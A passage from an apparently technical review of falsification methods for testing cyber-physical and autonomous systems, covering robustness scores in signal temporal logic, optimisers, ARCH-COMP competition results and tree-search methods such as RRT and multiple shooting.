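The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, still recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect. However, *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that in train-control software, covering all pairs caught only 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average, and covering all combinations of four caught only 60%. Inserted faults may differ from natural ones, but the result is a reason to check the rule before applying it to control software.

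The response of control software depends on what came before, unlike that of a form with 20 fields. Kuhn and his co-authors warned in 2004 that their method might work less well where the order of events matters. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) gives an example with a file system. Six tests cover every pair of values for four inputs, but they miss a fault that appears only when a program fills a file and then tries to write at its end. Swapping the third and fourth tests exposes the fault.

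They also prove that to include every ordered series of s combinations, the tester has to run s complete covering sets one after another. This takes few tests, but one combination counts as following another even if others come between them. Six devices can be connected in 720 different orders. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* uses the same loose definition of order to reduce these to ten tests, which put any three of the devices in every possible order. According to NIST, when failure reports involve sequences, the failure usually depends on whether one event happened at any point before another.

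That does not hold in the lost-readings example, where losing every second reading produces ten losses in order but never causes a failure. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses coverage of *adjacent* combinations, which comes closer to what is needed.

A tester could instead treat every time step as a separate factor. Covering all combinations of five readings is then certain to include five losses in a row, and it takes at least 32 tests. But this works only because the failure involves so few steps. In the crosswalk test, a collision depends on the pedestrian's position, which results from the accelerations at every step so far. A handful of the 600 numbers will rarely decide the outcome, so t would have to be far too large to be practical.

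### Describing the disturbances more coarsely

Most physical disturbances change slowly compared with the simulator's time step. A tester can therefore set the wind speed at five moments, called *control points*, and have the program interpolate between them with straight lines or a smooth curve. The tester then searches over five wind speeds instead of one for each of 100 time steps. The falsification toolbox S-TaLiRo represents its input signals this way.

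Holding each disturbance for several steps also reduces the number of sequences. The motorway merge with three other drivers has 3^60 sequences. If the drivers keep each choice for four seconds instead of one, only 3^15 remain, or about 14 million. A thousand processors can simulate them all in four hours.

In the lost-readings example, such a reduction leaves out the most likely failures. If each block of four readings is either lost or received as a whole, only 32 sequences remain, and 19 of them fail, so the tester quickly learns that the system can fail. But every failure now contains at least eight losses in a row. The most likely of these is 729 times less likely than the most likely failure in the full set, which has five losses. An engineer who saw only the coarse results would underestimate how easily the system fails.

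The smaller set can exclude failures that depend on quick changes. If the controller also mishandled a single reading that arrives between two losses, no sequence made of blocks of four would reveal it. Control points similarly exclude gusts that come and go between them, including any that match an aircraft's natural rate of oscillation. Some tree searches reduce this risk by starting with long time steps and trying shorter ones later.

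A sensor error that the tester holds for ten steps becomes a steady bias, whereas independent errors partly cancel out from one step to the next. Such a bias may be a realistic fault in a badly calibrated sensor, and if so, the disturbance model should represent it. A model that treats errors as independent gives the held error a very low probability.

### Solving a traffic scene one pair at a time

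A tester can also divide up the scene instead of coarsening the disturbances. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated an autonomous car turning left onto a two-lane road while four other vehicles drive along it. They described each vehicle by its position, speed, turn signal and lane, which gave 900 states per vehicle. All five vehicles together have about 6 × 10^14 combined states, but a pair has 900², or 810,000, which is few enough to make the recursion for v(s) practical.

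They therefore calculated the failure probability separately for the autonomous car and each of the other vehicles. A neural network then combined the four results:

v(s) ≈ w0(s) · v0(s) + w1(s) · v1(s1) + … + w4(s) · v4(s4)

Here v1 to v4 are the solutions for the pairs, and s1 to s4 are the parts of the state that concern each pair. The weights w0 to w4 add up to one and depend on the situation, so the network can give most weight to whichever vehicle matters at the moment. The network learns the estimate v0 from simulations of the whole scene to capture effects that no single pair shows. A simpler version in the survey by Corso and colleagues takes the mean, maximum or minimum of the pair results and adds a learned correction.

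At each step, a vehicle could take one of seven actions, such as braking, speeding up, or switching its turn signal on or off. With four vehicles, that makes 7^4 = 2,401 combinations per step. The experimenters reduced this to 28 by letting only one vehicle depart from normal driving at a time. This rules out failures in which two drivers do something unusual at the same instant. But a step lasts only 0.18 seconds, so two drivers can still act almost together, and the restriction probably matters less than it seems.

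They then used the combined values to choose disturbances that lead towards failures, and compared the results with three other ways of choosing them. The last column gives the average log-likelihood of the disturbances in the failures found, where a value closer to zero means more ordinary driving:

| Choice of disturbances | Runs that failed, two vehicles | Runs that failed, five vehicles | Log-likelihood, five vehicles |
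|---|---|---|---|
| Real probabilities | 0.8% | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Probabilities tuned towards failure (cross-entropy method) | 0.9% | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Failure probability of each state | 16.7% | 22.2% | −0.95 |

With five vehicles, their method produced failures about 200 times as often as random testing, and the failures were much more plausible than those from equally likely disturbances. In one failure, a car signals a turn but drives straight, and the autonomous car pulls out in front of it.

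The percentages don't include the computation used to solve the pairs and train the network. If the values of v were exact rather than approximate, every run that started from a state where failure is possible would end in failure, well above the observed 22%. The network can learn about failures that need three vehicles, but it has to come across them in simulation first, with little help from the pair solutions. Even so, Corso (2021) reports in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* that combining separately solved subproblems worked better than learning from scratch.

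### Replacing a perception system by its best and worst case

Camera input enlarges the search space far more than adding vehicles does. A single colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different forms, a number with more than four million digits. Most of these pictures are meaningless noise, and many of the rest make no difference to what the car does. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives a method for working out in which situations the picture matters before examining any pictures.

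They tested an emergency braking system that uses radar up to 30 metres and relies on a neural network to recognise more distant obstacles in camera images. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace the network with a perfect one that always recognises the car ahead. The only remaining inputs are the initial speed and distance, and a falsification tool maps which combinations are safe.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and make the same map again.
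3. Keep the combinations that are safe with perfect recognition but unsafe with constant errors. Dreossi and his co-authors call these the *region of uncertainty*.
4. Look for pictures in this region that the real network gets wrong, and run the complete system on them.

Some combinations are unsafe even with perfect recognition, so they are already failures, and the network doesn't cause them. There is also no need to test with pictures the combinations that are safe even when recognition is always wrong.

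For the fourth step, they generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The network AlexNet tended to fail to detect cars in the middle of the road. One such failure, at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, led to a collision, but in another, at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, the system still stopped in time. When they moved the car to one side in another collision case, the network recognised it and the system braked successfully.

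A second network, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a car less than five metres away. A test of the network alone would count this as a fault, but at that distance the braking system uses radar instead of the camera. The number of errors a perception system makes is therefore a poor guide to the safety of the car that uses it.

The reduction depends on constant errors being the worst case. This assumption is reasonable for a braking system that reacts to each detection, since missing the obstacle every time gives it the least warning. It may not hold for software that tracks objects over time. A network that alternates between right and wrong answers could make such software restart tracking repeatedly, and do more harm than one that never detects the obstacle. The region of uncertainty would then be too small, and the search would skip some failures.

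Using only three picture variables restricts the tests further, because rain, glare or a second vehicle would never appear. Dreossi and his co-authors also had to specify by hand how the variables correspond to distances in the braking model. They do not expect to prove such complex systems safe, but suggest that the same division could support a proof if analysts could verify both extreme versions and then cover the whole region of uncertainty.

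## Using near-misses to guide a search over whole sequences

Even after these reductions, a tester usually has far more sequences than they can simulate in the time available. Most sequences pass, but some come much closer to failure than others, and a search can use that difference to decide what to try next. This works even with the most basic simulators, as long as they return a number showing how close each complete sequence came to failure, instead of only pass or fail.

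### Why a verdict is not enough

Suppose a tester in the lost-readings example starts with a run in which every reading arrives and changes it a little at a time. A pass/fail verdict doesn't show which changes to keep. All 6,195 sequences with one to four losses pass, just like the sequence with none. Of the 15,504 sequences with exactly five losses, only 16 fail.

The tester can score each run by its longest streak of losses, flip one reading at a time between received and lost, and keep each flip that lengthens the longest streak. While that streak is shorter than five, losing a received reading next to it makes it longer. At least one of the 20 possible flips therefore helps, and five improvements are enough, so the search takes at most about 100 runs. It takes about 30 on average if the tester tries the flips in random order, while random testing at the real loss rate takes about 6,900.

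The score helps because it rewards each of the five losses separately, so the tester doesn't have to guess all five at once. The comparison with 6,900 runs overstates the search's advantage, though, because a tester who only wants to find a failure could toss a fair coin to decide whether each reading is lost, and would need about four runs. Guided search does better than coin tossing when failing sequences are few as well as improbable. If the system failed only after 15 losses in a row, coin tossing would take about 9,400 runs on average and guided search at most about 300.

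### Robustness

Real requirements involve distances, speeds and deadlines, and a tester needs a way to turn any of them into a score. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit, and longer rules combine these with "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". *Robustness* is a number that measures how far a trajectory stayed from violating such a rule. The usual definition, which Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, also use, builds it up from the parts of the rule:

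- A comparison has its margin as its value, so "h is below 500" has the value 500 − h.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, because both must hold, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

Take the rule against near mid-air collisions. With h and v for the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft, in feet, it reads

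always not (h < 500 and v < 100)

The bracket has the value min(500 − h, 100 − v). Reversing the sign gives max(h − 500, v − 100), and "always" takes the smallest of these values over the whole run. In a run of five seconds, the numbers might be:

| Second | h (feet) | v (feet) | h − 500 | v − 100 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 350 | 2,500 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 250 | 1,300 | 150 | 1,300 |
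| 3 | 700 | 160 | 200 | 60 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 130 | −100 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 60 | 700 | −40 | 700 |

The smallest value in the last column is 30, so the robustness is 30. The aircraft were too close horizontally in second 4, but the run stayed within the rule because their vertical distance was 30 feet more than the minimum. If they had been 80 feet apart vertically then, the robustness would have been −20, which is a violation. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a value of exactly zero is inconclusive.

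Arjomandbigdeli and his co-authors give the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three of seven control points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within that time, for a robustness of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, for a robustness of −0.21. A pass/fail verdict would be the same for the first run as for one in which the car never moved.

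### Where the score misleads

Under the maximum and minimum rules, quantities with large numerical values can hide changes in the others. Suppose the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically at their closest horizontal approach, for a robustness of 500. If the search reduces the vertical distance to 5 feet, the robustness is still 500, even though a collision requires the aircraft to be close vertically.

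A rule from a standard benchmark, the simulated car with automatic transmission, has the same trouble. If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first eight. The robustness is

max(highest engine speed − 3,000, 50 − highest car speed in the first 8 seconds)

The second term can never exceed 50, so the car's speed makes no difference to the score whenever the engine goes above 3,050 rpm. Dividing each quantity by its range would help, but Corso and colleagues point out that testers may not know the ranges in advance. The tool ForeSee scores selected parts of the rule and checks only whether the others are true or false.

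Robustness also changes unevenly. In the aircraft example, the score depends only on second 4, so modest changes at any other moment don't affect it. When a different moment becomes the worst one, the slope of the score changes abruptly. If a rule concerns whole numbers, such as gears, the score can stay the same over a wide range of inputs, which again leaves the search with no direction. Arjomandbigdeli and his co-authors found such plateaus in two gear requirements that their tool failed to falsify in their main comparison.

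Smooth versions of robustness replace the minimum of n values z by an expression such as

−(1/k) · ln Σ exp(−k·z)

Every moment then contributes a little to the result, and a large k brings it close to the true minimum. But the result can be below that minimum by up to ln(n)/k, so a passing run may get a negative score. Smoothing the score also doesn't remove abrupt changes in the system's behavior. The crosswalk car, for example, still doesn't respond to the pedestrian until its sensors locate that person in the road.

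### Simulated annealing

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes the loop that most falsification tools follow. The tool proposes an input, simulates it, computes the robustness ρ, and uses the results so far to propose the next input, until ρ falls below zero or the budget runs out. Optimisers differ mainly in how they choose the next input.

*Simulated annealing* keeps one current sequence x and alters it at random to get x′. If x′ has lower robustness, it replaces x. If it has higher robustness, it still replaces x with probability

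exp(−β · (ρ(x′) − ρ(x)))

The search has a 37% chance of accepting a run that is 10 feet safer when β = 0.1, and a 0.7% chance when β = 0.5. It usually starts with a small β and raises it gradually. Accepting some safer runs lets the search escape a *local minimum*, a sequence that every small change makes safer even though failures exist elsewhere.

Disturbances have limits, such as a maximum gust strength, and a random change may exceed them. Corso and colleagues describe a method called hit-and-run that avoids this. The search picks a random direction, works out how far it can go that way without breaking a limit, and picks a random point in that range. A later version chooses the step separately for each number, so that a tight limit on one disturbance does not restrict the steps for the others.

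The method suits fast simulations and scores with many local minima because it assumes almost nothing about the shape of the score. Its weakness is that it makes each proposal without using any information about which direction lowers the score. In a space of d numbers, a random direction typically has about 1/√d of its length along the direction that lowers the score fastest. This is 32% for ten control points but 4% for the 600 numbers of the crosswalk test, and half of all random directions point the wrong way.

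### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of sequences. In each generation, it simulates them all, favours those with the lowest robustness, combines pairs of them, and alters some of the results at random. In the lost-readings example, one sequence might lose readings 9 and 10 and another readings 11 to 13. Joining the first half of one to the second half of the other produces five losses in a row, although neither parent had more than three.

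Joining works well there because a lost reading means the same whatever came before it. In a traffic test, however, the second half of a sequence may bring a pedestrian close to the car only because of where the first half left them both. After a different first half, the same movements may not bring the pedestrian near the car. Corso and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms are not guaranteed to converge, but that testers have used them successfully on very large input spaces, including collision avoidance with several aircraft.

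The best-known variant for continuous numbers is *CMA-ES*, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It describes promising inputs by a bell-shaped distribution with a centre, a width and a shape, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the distribution and simulate them.
2. Rank them by robustness.
3. Move the centre towards the best ones.
4. Stretch the distribution along directions in which recent steps have succeeded, and adjust its width.

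If opening the throttle works only together with releasing the brake, CMA-ES can learn to change both at once. It uses the ranking of the scores rather than their values, so a few extreme scores do not distort the search. But the ranking can't restore information that the maximum rule has discarded. CMA-ES describes the shape of its search distribution with a table of d(d+1)/2 numbers, where d is the number of parameters being searched. That is 55 numbers for ten control points and 180,300 for the crosswalk test. A few thousand simulations can be enough to estimate the first table but not the second.

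### Bayesian optimisation

If one simulation takes an hour, spending a few seconds of computing on choosing the next one is worthwhile. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a *surrogate model* to all the runs so far. This is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the robustness of any untested input along with a margin of uncertainty. The tool picks the input that looks most promising, simulates it, adds the result and refits the model.

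Suppose the model predicts a robustness of 20 for one input, with a standard deviation of 5, and 50 for another, with a standard deviation of 40. The second input is more likely to fail despite its higher predicted robustness, because its chance of falling below zero is 11%, compared with about 3 in 100,000 for the first. A search for failures would therefore simulate the second. The rule for choosing inputs determines how the tool balances inputs with low predicted robustness against regions where the model's predictions are uncertain.

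Unlike simulated annealing, the method uses every earlier result for each decision. It can also account for randomness in the simulator that the tester doesn't control. The time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, which hardly matters for a few hundred runs but is impractical for hundreds of thousands.

High-dimensional spaces are harder to search because the surrogate predicts well only near tested inputs. If a run is informative about inputs within a fifth of each range, it covers 0.2^10 of a ten-dimensional space, or one part in ten million. After 1,500 runs, the surrogate's predictions are still unreliable almost everywhere, unless only a few of the inputs matter or the score varies slowly. Standard versions also assume that the score is smooth, so a jump in robustness distorts the predictions around it. A variant called Part-X divides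 the space into regions, fits a separate model to each, and assumes only that robustness is locally continuous.

### The falsification competitions

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools on the same problems. Under the falsification rules in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), a tool makes ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Teams use their own computers and submit the failing inputs they find, most of which an independent program checks. The mean number of simulations covers only successful attempts, so a tool that succeeds rarely but quickly can look efficient.

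The models include the car with automatic transmission, a chain of five cars, an engine's fuel control, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a pacemaker, and a levitating magnet and a power station's steam condenser, both controlled by neural networks. Teams choose how to describe the inputs over time in one part of the competition, but in the other they must use a fixed format in which inputs stay constant between control points.

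Eight tools took part in 2026. ATheNA applies simulated annealing to a mixture of robustness and a score that engineers write by hand for each requirement. ForeSee uses CMA-ES, and Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation. CRLFal trains a program to choose inputs as the run unfolds, and GLLMPro asks the language model GPT-5 for them. Results for four requirements in the fixed format show how much the tools differ. Each entry gives the successful attempts out of ten and the mean number of simulations:

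| Requirement | Random inputs | ATheNA | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Car speed below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| Last two of five cars keep regaining a safe gap | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (523) | 1 (1,387) | 8 (44) | no result |
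| Pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | 10 (130) | 0 | 10 (201) | no result | 10 (5) |

Ψ-TaLiRo has to split 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, so its figures understate how well it could perform with 1,500 for each. CRLFal used a self-imposed limit of 100 simulations.

Holding the throttle fully open, as an engineer would, barely exceeds the speed limit of 120. The failing inputs therefore occupy a tiny corner of the search space, and 15,000 random runs found none of them. ATheNA also found none, although its handwritten score rewards high throttle and low brakes, probably because most random steps near a corner lead away from it.

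GLLMPro broke this limit on the first run of every attempt, before it had any robustness value to learn from. Arjomandbigdeli et al. had similar results with their own tool and investigated why. A small model given only numbered inputs and scores needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one attempt out of ten. When they added the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "speed", it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. The model was evidently using knowledge of cars. Its training data may also have included these benchmarks, since they have been public for years.

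With a larger model and at most 100 simulations per attempt, their tool ranked first against the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. It never found a violation of the condenser requirement or of a version of the magnet requirement that allows larger errors, where the names are less helpful. Each proposal for the transmission model took about 82 seconds, so the approach makes most sense when simulations are slow.

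FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, has the most complete record. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that it violated all 21 requirements it entered in the free format, in every attempt, with means between 1 and 192 simulations. FReaK fits a surrogate to the system's motion instead of to the robustness value. It then calculates which input would bring the surrogate closest to violating the requirement, simulates that input on the real model, and refits the surrogate if the run passes. One simulation contains many successive states, so it provides far more data for fitting such a surrogate than a single robustness value could. With fixed inputs, FReaK needed about 1,350 simulations on average to violate the requirement on the gap between the last two cars.

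In 2026, every tool that tried the requirements for the steam condenser and SB2, a synthetic model built as a test problem, failed to find an input that violated them. Such inputs do exist for the steam condenser, because FReaK found them in all ten attempts in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. No tool found one for SB2 in 2025 either. There may be none to find, and the competition results can't show whether there is.

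Khandait and his co-authors named no winner in either year. The benchmarks are also easier than the list of defeats suggests. In the 2026 results for fixed inputs, random testing found violations of 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten attempts. Random inputs reach these failures within a few hundred runs. Failures in a mature car or aircraft are far rarer, so good results on these benchmarks may not carry over.

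The competition also exposes a problem with Part-X, which estimates what share of the input space fails. For one gear requirement with fixed inputs, its 95% upper bound on that share was zero. Yet Part-X itself found a violation in every attempt, and random testing took 74 runs on average to find one, which suggests that more than 1% of the space fails.

### Systems controlled by neural networks

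In 2021, Song and colleagues asked whether tools built for conventional controllers also work on AI controllers. They took nine industrial systems, including cruise control, lane keeping, a wind turbine and a chemical reactor, and trained neural networks to replace the original controllers. They kept only the networks that passed 100 random simulations. They then ran four optimisers 30 times on each, with 300 simulations per run: CMA-ES, simulated annealing, the Nelder–Mead method (which moves a small group of points downhill), and SOAR (which restarts its search adaptively).

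Every optimiser missed at least one system that another could break. The engine's fuel control gave the sharpest contrast:

| Optimiser | Toolbox | Original controller, successes out of 30 | One neural controller, successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | Breach | 0 | 30 |
| CMA-ES | Breach | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated annealing | S-TaLiRo | 9 | 0 |
| SOAR | S-TaLiRo | 11 | 0 |

Song and colleagues treat their results as proof of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no optimiser beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. An experiment on nine systems can only illustrate the theorem. On the fuel control, the results also divide exactly between the two toolboxes, which use different techniques to improve performance, so the toolbox may matter as much as the optimiser.

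They also concluded that existing methods fall short on AI controllers. For several of these controllers, no optimiser found a failure, but some of them may be safe. Cases such as the fuel control are firmer evidence, because one optimiser found failures there that another missed.

Researchers have since built methods for neural controllers. *FalsifAI* (2022), cited in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), guides its search by how thoroughly the tests have exercised the controller over time. Elimelech and colleagues tested an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural controller and found a failure with fewer inputs than sampling one after another required. FReaK's 2025 results include the neural controllers of both the magnet and the condenser, so a neural network no longer rules out falsification.

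The finding that every optimiser misses some failures has held up better. In the fixed format of 2026, ATheNA never found a violation of the speed limit of 120, ForeSee never found one of the pacemaker requirement, and Ψ-TaLiRo never found one of the magnet requirement that allows larger errors, although other tools found violations of all three.

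## Building failing sequences step by step from saved states

The optimisers in the falsification competitions treat a disturbance sequence as one long list of numbers. If they change only the last number, they still have to simulate the whole run again. A tester whose simulator can return to an earlier state can instead save promising partial runs and try several continuations from each.

The lost-readings example shows how much simulation this can save. The search over whole sequences took about 30 runs on average, or 600 simulated readings. The tester could instead simulate one reading at a time and save the state after each loss. If the next reading arrives, the tester returns to the saved state and simulates losing it. Five losses in a row then take at most 10 simulated readings, or at most 30 if the simulator cannot save states and the tester has to replay each beginning. For a system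 that fails only after 15 losses in a row, the maximum is 30 readings with saved states and 240 with replay, compared with about 6,000 for the search over whole sequences.

The example is an easy case, because the current streak of losses shows exactly which state to save. In a traffic scene, it is much harder to tell which partial runs are worth simulating further, and the methods below differ mainly in how they choose them.

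### Rapidly exploring random trees

LaValle published the *rapidly exploring random tree*, or RRT, in 1998 as a way to plan the movements of robots. In testing, disturbances take the place of the robot's controls, and a failure takes the place of its destination. The basic version, as Corso and colleagues set it out, works like this:

1. Start a tree that contains only the starting state.
2. Pick a random target anywhere in the state space.
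3. Find the saved state nearest to the target.
4. Choose a disturbance that should move this state towards the target. With a black box, the program can try several at random and keep the one that ends closest.
5. Simulate one step from the saved state: s(new) = f(s(near), x(new)).
6. Add the new state to the tree, linked to the state it came from, and go back to line 2.

When the tree reaches a failure, following the links back to the start gives the whole disturbance sequence.

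The random targets spread the tree out. Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 12, and the tree holds the states 0, 1, 2 and 10. Every target above 6 is nearest to 10, so the program extends state 10 half the time but state 1 only one time in twelve. This preference for isolated states is called the *Voronoi bias*.

RRT needs no robustness score, which helps when the score is misleading. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) gives an example from the simulated car with automatic transmission, whose engine must stay above 1,000 revolutions per minute for the next second whenever it reaches 4,770. CMA-ES broke this rule in 12 of 50 attempts with 2,500 simulations each. With a second condition about the car's speed added, CMA-ES succeeded in none, although the same input still broke the combined rule.

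*Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) searched for crashes between two simulated racing cars that ran the same driving software. Each second, the test program could make the opponent drive 20% slower or faster than planned, and it tried both options from every state it extended. It measured the distance between states using only the tested car's progress round the track and the opponent's lead, and it picked target states in which the cars were within 5% of a lap of each other.

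The tests found crashes with all five driving programs. For one that steers towards the widest gap, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) found 52 distinct crashes and random speed changes found 21, counting crashes close together on the track as one. For some of the others, RRT found tens to hundreds of times as many crashes in the second half of the track as random speed changes did. A random run has to get through the first half of the track without crashing before it can reach the second, whereas RRT can continue from any saved state in which both cars are still racing.

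### Poor distances, unreachable targets and blocked paths

The straight-line distance between two states ignores how the system moves. A car that has just passed a pedestrian is only a few metres away from them, but it can't drive backwards to hit them. A better measure estimates how long the system would need to reach the target:

time = distance / v

Here v is the fastest rate at which any available disturbance can reduce the distance. If no disturbance can reduce the distance, the time is infinite and the program looks for another state to extend. Calculating v exactly requires the system's equations, but a tester can estimate it from short simulations.

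This measure comes from Kim, Esposito and Kumar, who also explained in 2005 why testing a system with RRT is harder than steering a robot with it. Engineers design a robot's controls to take it where it needs to go, but gusts and sensor errors can push a system into only a small part of its state space. Most random targets lie outside that part, and the saved states nearest to them are on its edge, so the program keeps extending those states without making progress.

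One remedy is to make a state look further away each time an attempt to extend it adds nothing new:

adjusted distance = distance + λ · (number of failed extensions)

The tester sets λ to balance the two terms. Another is to choose better targets. Kim and his co-authors drew them from a bell curve centred near dangerous states and adjusted its width σ to the share β of recent extensions that had brought the tree closer to the target:

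σ = σ(min) + (1 − β) · (σ(max) − σ(min))

While the tree keeps growing towards its targets, the curve narrows and the search concentrates on the dangerous area. When the tree gets stuck, the curve widens again. Other versions divide the state space into regions and place more targets in those the tree has covered thinly.

Neither remedy helps when a failure depends on how the system got to a state. Ernst and Fejlek describe a quantity y that starts at 0 and can rise or fall by at most 1 per second for 30 seconds. If y ever exceeds 6, it must stay above −6 throughout the run. Breaking this rule takes little more than 18 seconds, 6 to climb and 12 to come down, yet RRT is very unlikely to find such a run. By the time a path has climbed to 6, the tree already contains lower states that it reached without climbing first. These are nearer to the low targets, so RRT extends them instead of the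 path that climbed.

The tree no longer has the Markov property here, because y and the time alone do not determine whether a run can still fail. Adding a yes/no entry for "y has exceeded 6" to the state would restore it, provided the distance measure keeps the two groups of states apart. Ernst and Fejlek chose a more general remedy that works without saved states. Their program keeps complete runs, picks the one whose output comes closest to a random target, and slightly changes its whole input. They argue that little is lost by this when replay is the only way to return to a state. If the targets are spread evenly over time, each replay takes half as long as a full run on average and allows only one short extension.

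### Trying coarse and extreme disturbances first

*Las Vegas tree search* builds its tree from disturbances instead of states. Because many failures need only simple inputs, such as full throttle for half the run, *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018) sorts the possible disturbances into levels. At level 0, each input is at its minimum or maximum. Level 1 introduces the halfway value, level 2 the quarter and three-quarter values, and so on. With two inputs, such as throttle and brake, level 0 has four combinations, level 1 another four and level 2 another nine. Finer levels can also use shorter durations. For the automatic transmission, a disturbance lasted 15 seconds at the coarsest level and 7.5 at the finest.

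The program builds each run piece by piece. To choose the next piece, it first draws a level l with a probability proportional to

w(l) = (share of the level's disturbances still in play) / 2^l

The program can keep choosing a disturbance until it has led to a run that can no longer fail. At the beginning, all disturbances are available, so the program chooses level 0 about half of the time. As it rules out coarse disturbances, it chooses finer ones more often. Within the chosen level, it is equally likely to try a new disturbance, repeat any earlier choice, repeat the one with the lowest robustness so far, or repeat the one whose best known continuation had the lowest robustness.

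After each piece, the program also calculates the lowest and highest robustness that any continuation could produce. If the highest is below zero, the run has already failed. If the lowest is above zero, the run can no longer fail, so the program abandons it.

In a comparison on seven requirements, with 50 attempts at each and at most 300 simulations per attempt, Las Vegas tree search succeeded in all 350 attempts, CMA-ES in 296 and random inputs in 214. On an engine's fuel control, tree search needed 3.9 simulations on average, while CMA-ES needed 121 in its successful attempts. Tree search broke a speed limit of 120 after an average of 8.5 simulations, because the input required, full throttle and no brake, is one of the four combinations at level 0.

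CMA-ES was faster on one requirement about third gear, taking 13 simulations against 33 for Las Vegas tree search. More surprisingly, Las Vegas tree search also did better on a task that needed moderate inputs, keeping the car's speed between 50 and 60 for 20 seconds. It took 86 simulations on average, against 145 for CMA-ES. But a failure that depends on precise values at many moments would still force the search down to its finest levels, where the number of combinations explodes again.

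This advantage came entirely from the order in which the program tried its inputs, not from resuming saved simulations. The models ran in Simulink, a widely used simulation tool, in which pausing and resuming a run took longer than simulating it from the start. Ernst and colleagues therefore ran every simulation to the end and stored the outputs in the tree.

### Joining short segments

RRT and Las Vegas tree search build every run forwards from the starting state. *Multiple shooting* simulates many short pieces from different states and then looks for a way to connect them. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, made this work without the system's equations:

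1. Divide the state space into cells, and pick random states in the cells where a run can start.
2. Simulate a short segment from each state with a random disturbance, and record which cell it ends in.
3. Pick new random states in every cell reached, and repeat.
4. Search the recorded connections for a chain of cells that leads from a start to a failure, preferring chains with small gaps.
5. Simulate complete runs from the first cell of each chain. If one fails, stop. Otherwise, make the cells smaller and search again around the chains already found.

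The gaps arise because a new segment begins at a random point in the cell rather than where the previous one ended. If no point in a cell is further than ε from its centre, a gap is at most 2ε, so smaller cells mean smaller gaps. Zutshi and colleagues also calculated that if a connection appears in at least 5% of the segments from a cell, 59 segments are enough to find it with 95% probability.

The tests of multiple shooting used failures that are hard to find at random, with ten attempts of up to an hour for each. In one task, a particle moves across a grid in which each square pushes it differently. For one of its target squares, 100,000 random runs produced seven failures, and S-TaLiRo succeeded in one attempt out of ten. Multiple shooting succeeded in all ten and took 5.5 minutes on average. It also succeeded in every attempt at the other tasks, including one with a quadcopter that has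 14 state variables. The time comparison favours multiple shooting because it used four processor threads and S-TaLiRo used one, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference in success.

A chain with tiny gaps can still be impossible. Zutshi and colleagues give the example of a system that stops permanently when it reaches a certain line. One segment can end just before the line and the next can begin just beyond it, so the chain skips the stop that would have prevented the failure. No real run can cross the line, however small the gap becomes. The complete simulations in line 5 prevent such a chain from counting as a failure, but the search may waste time on it. The method can also miss failures that occur only from one exact starting state, since its random samples will almost never hit that state.

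### Returning to saved points and training backwards

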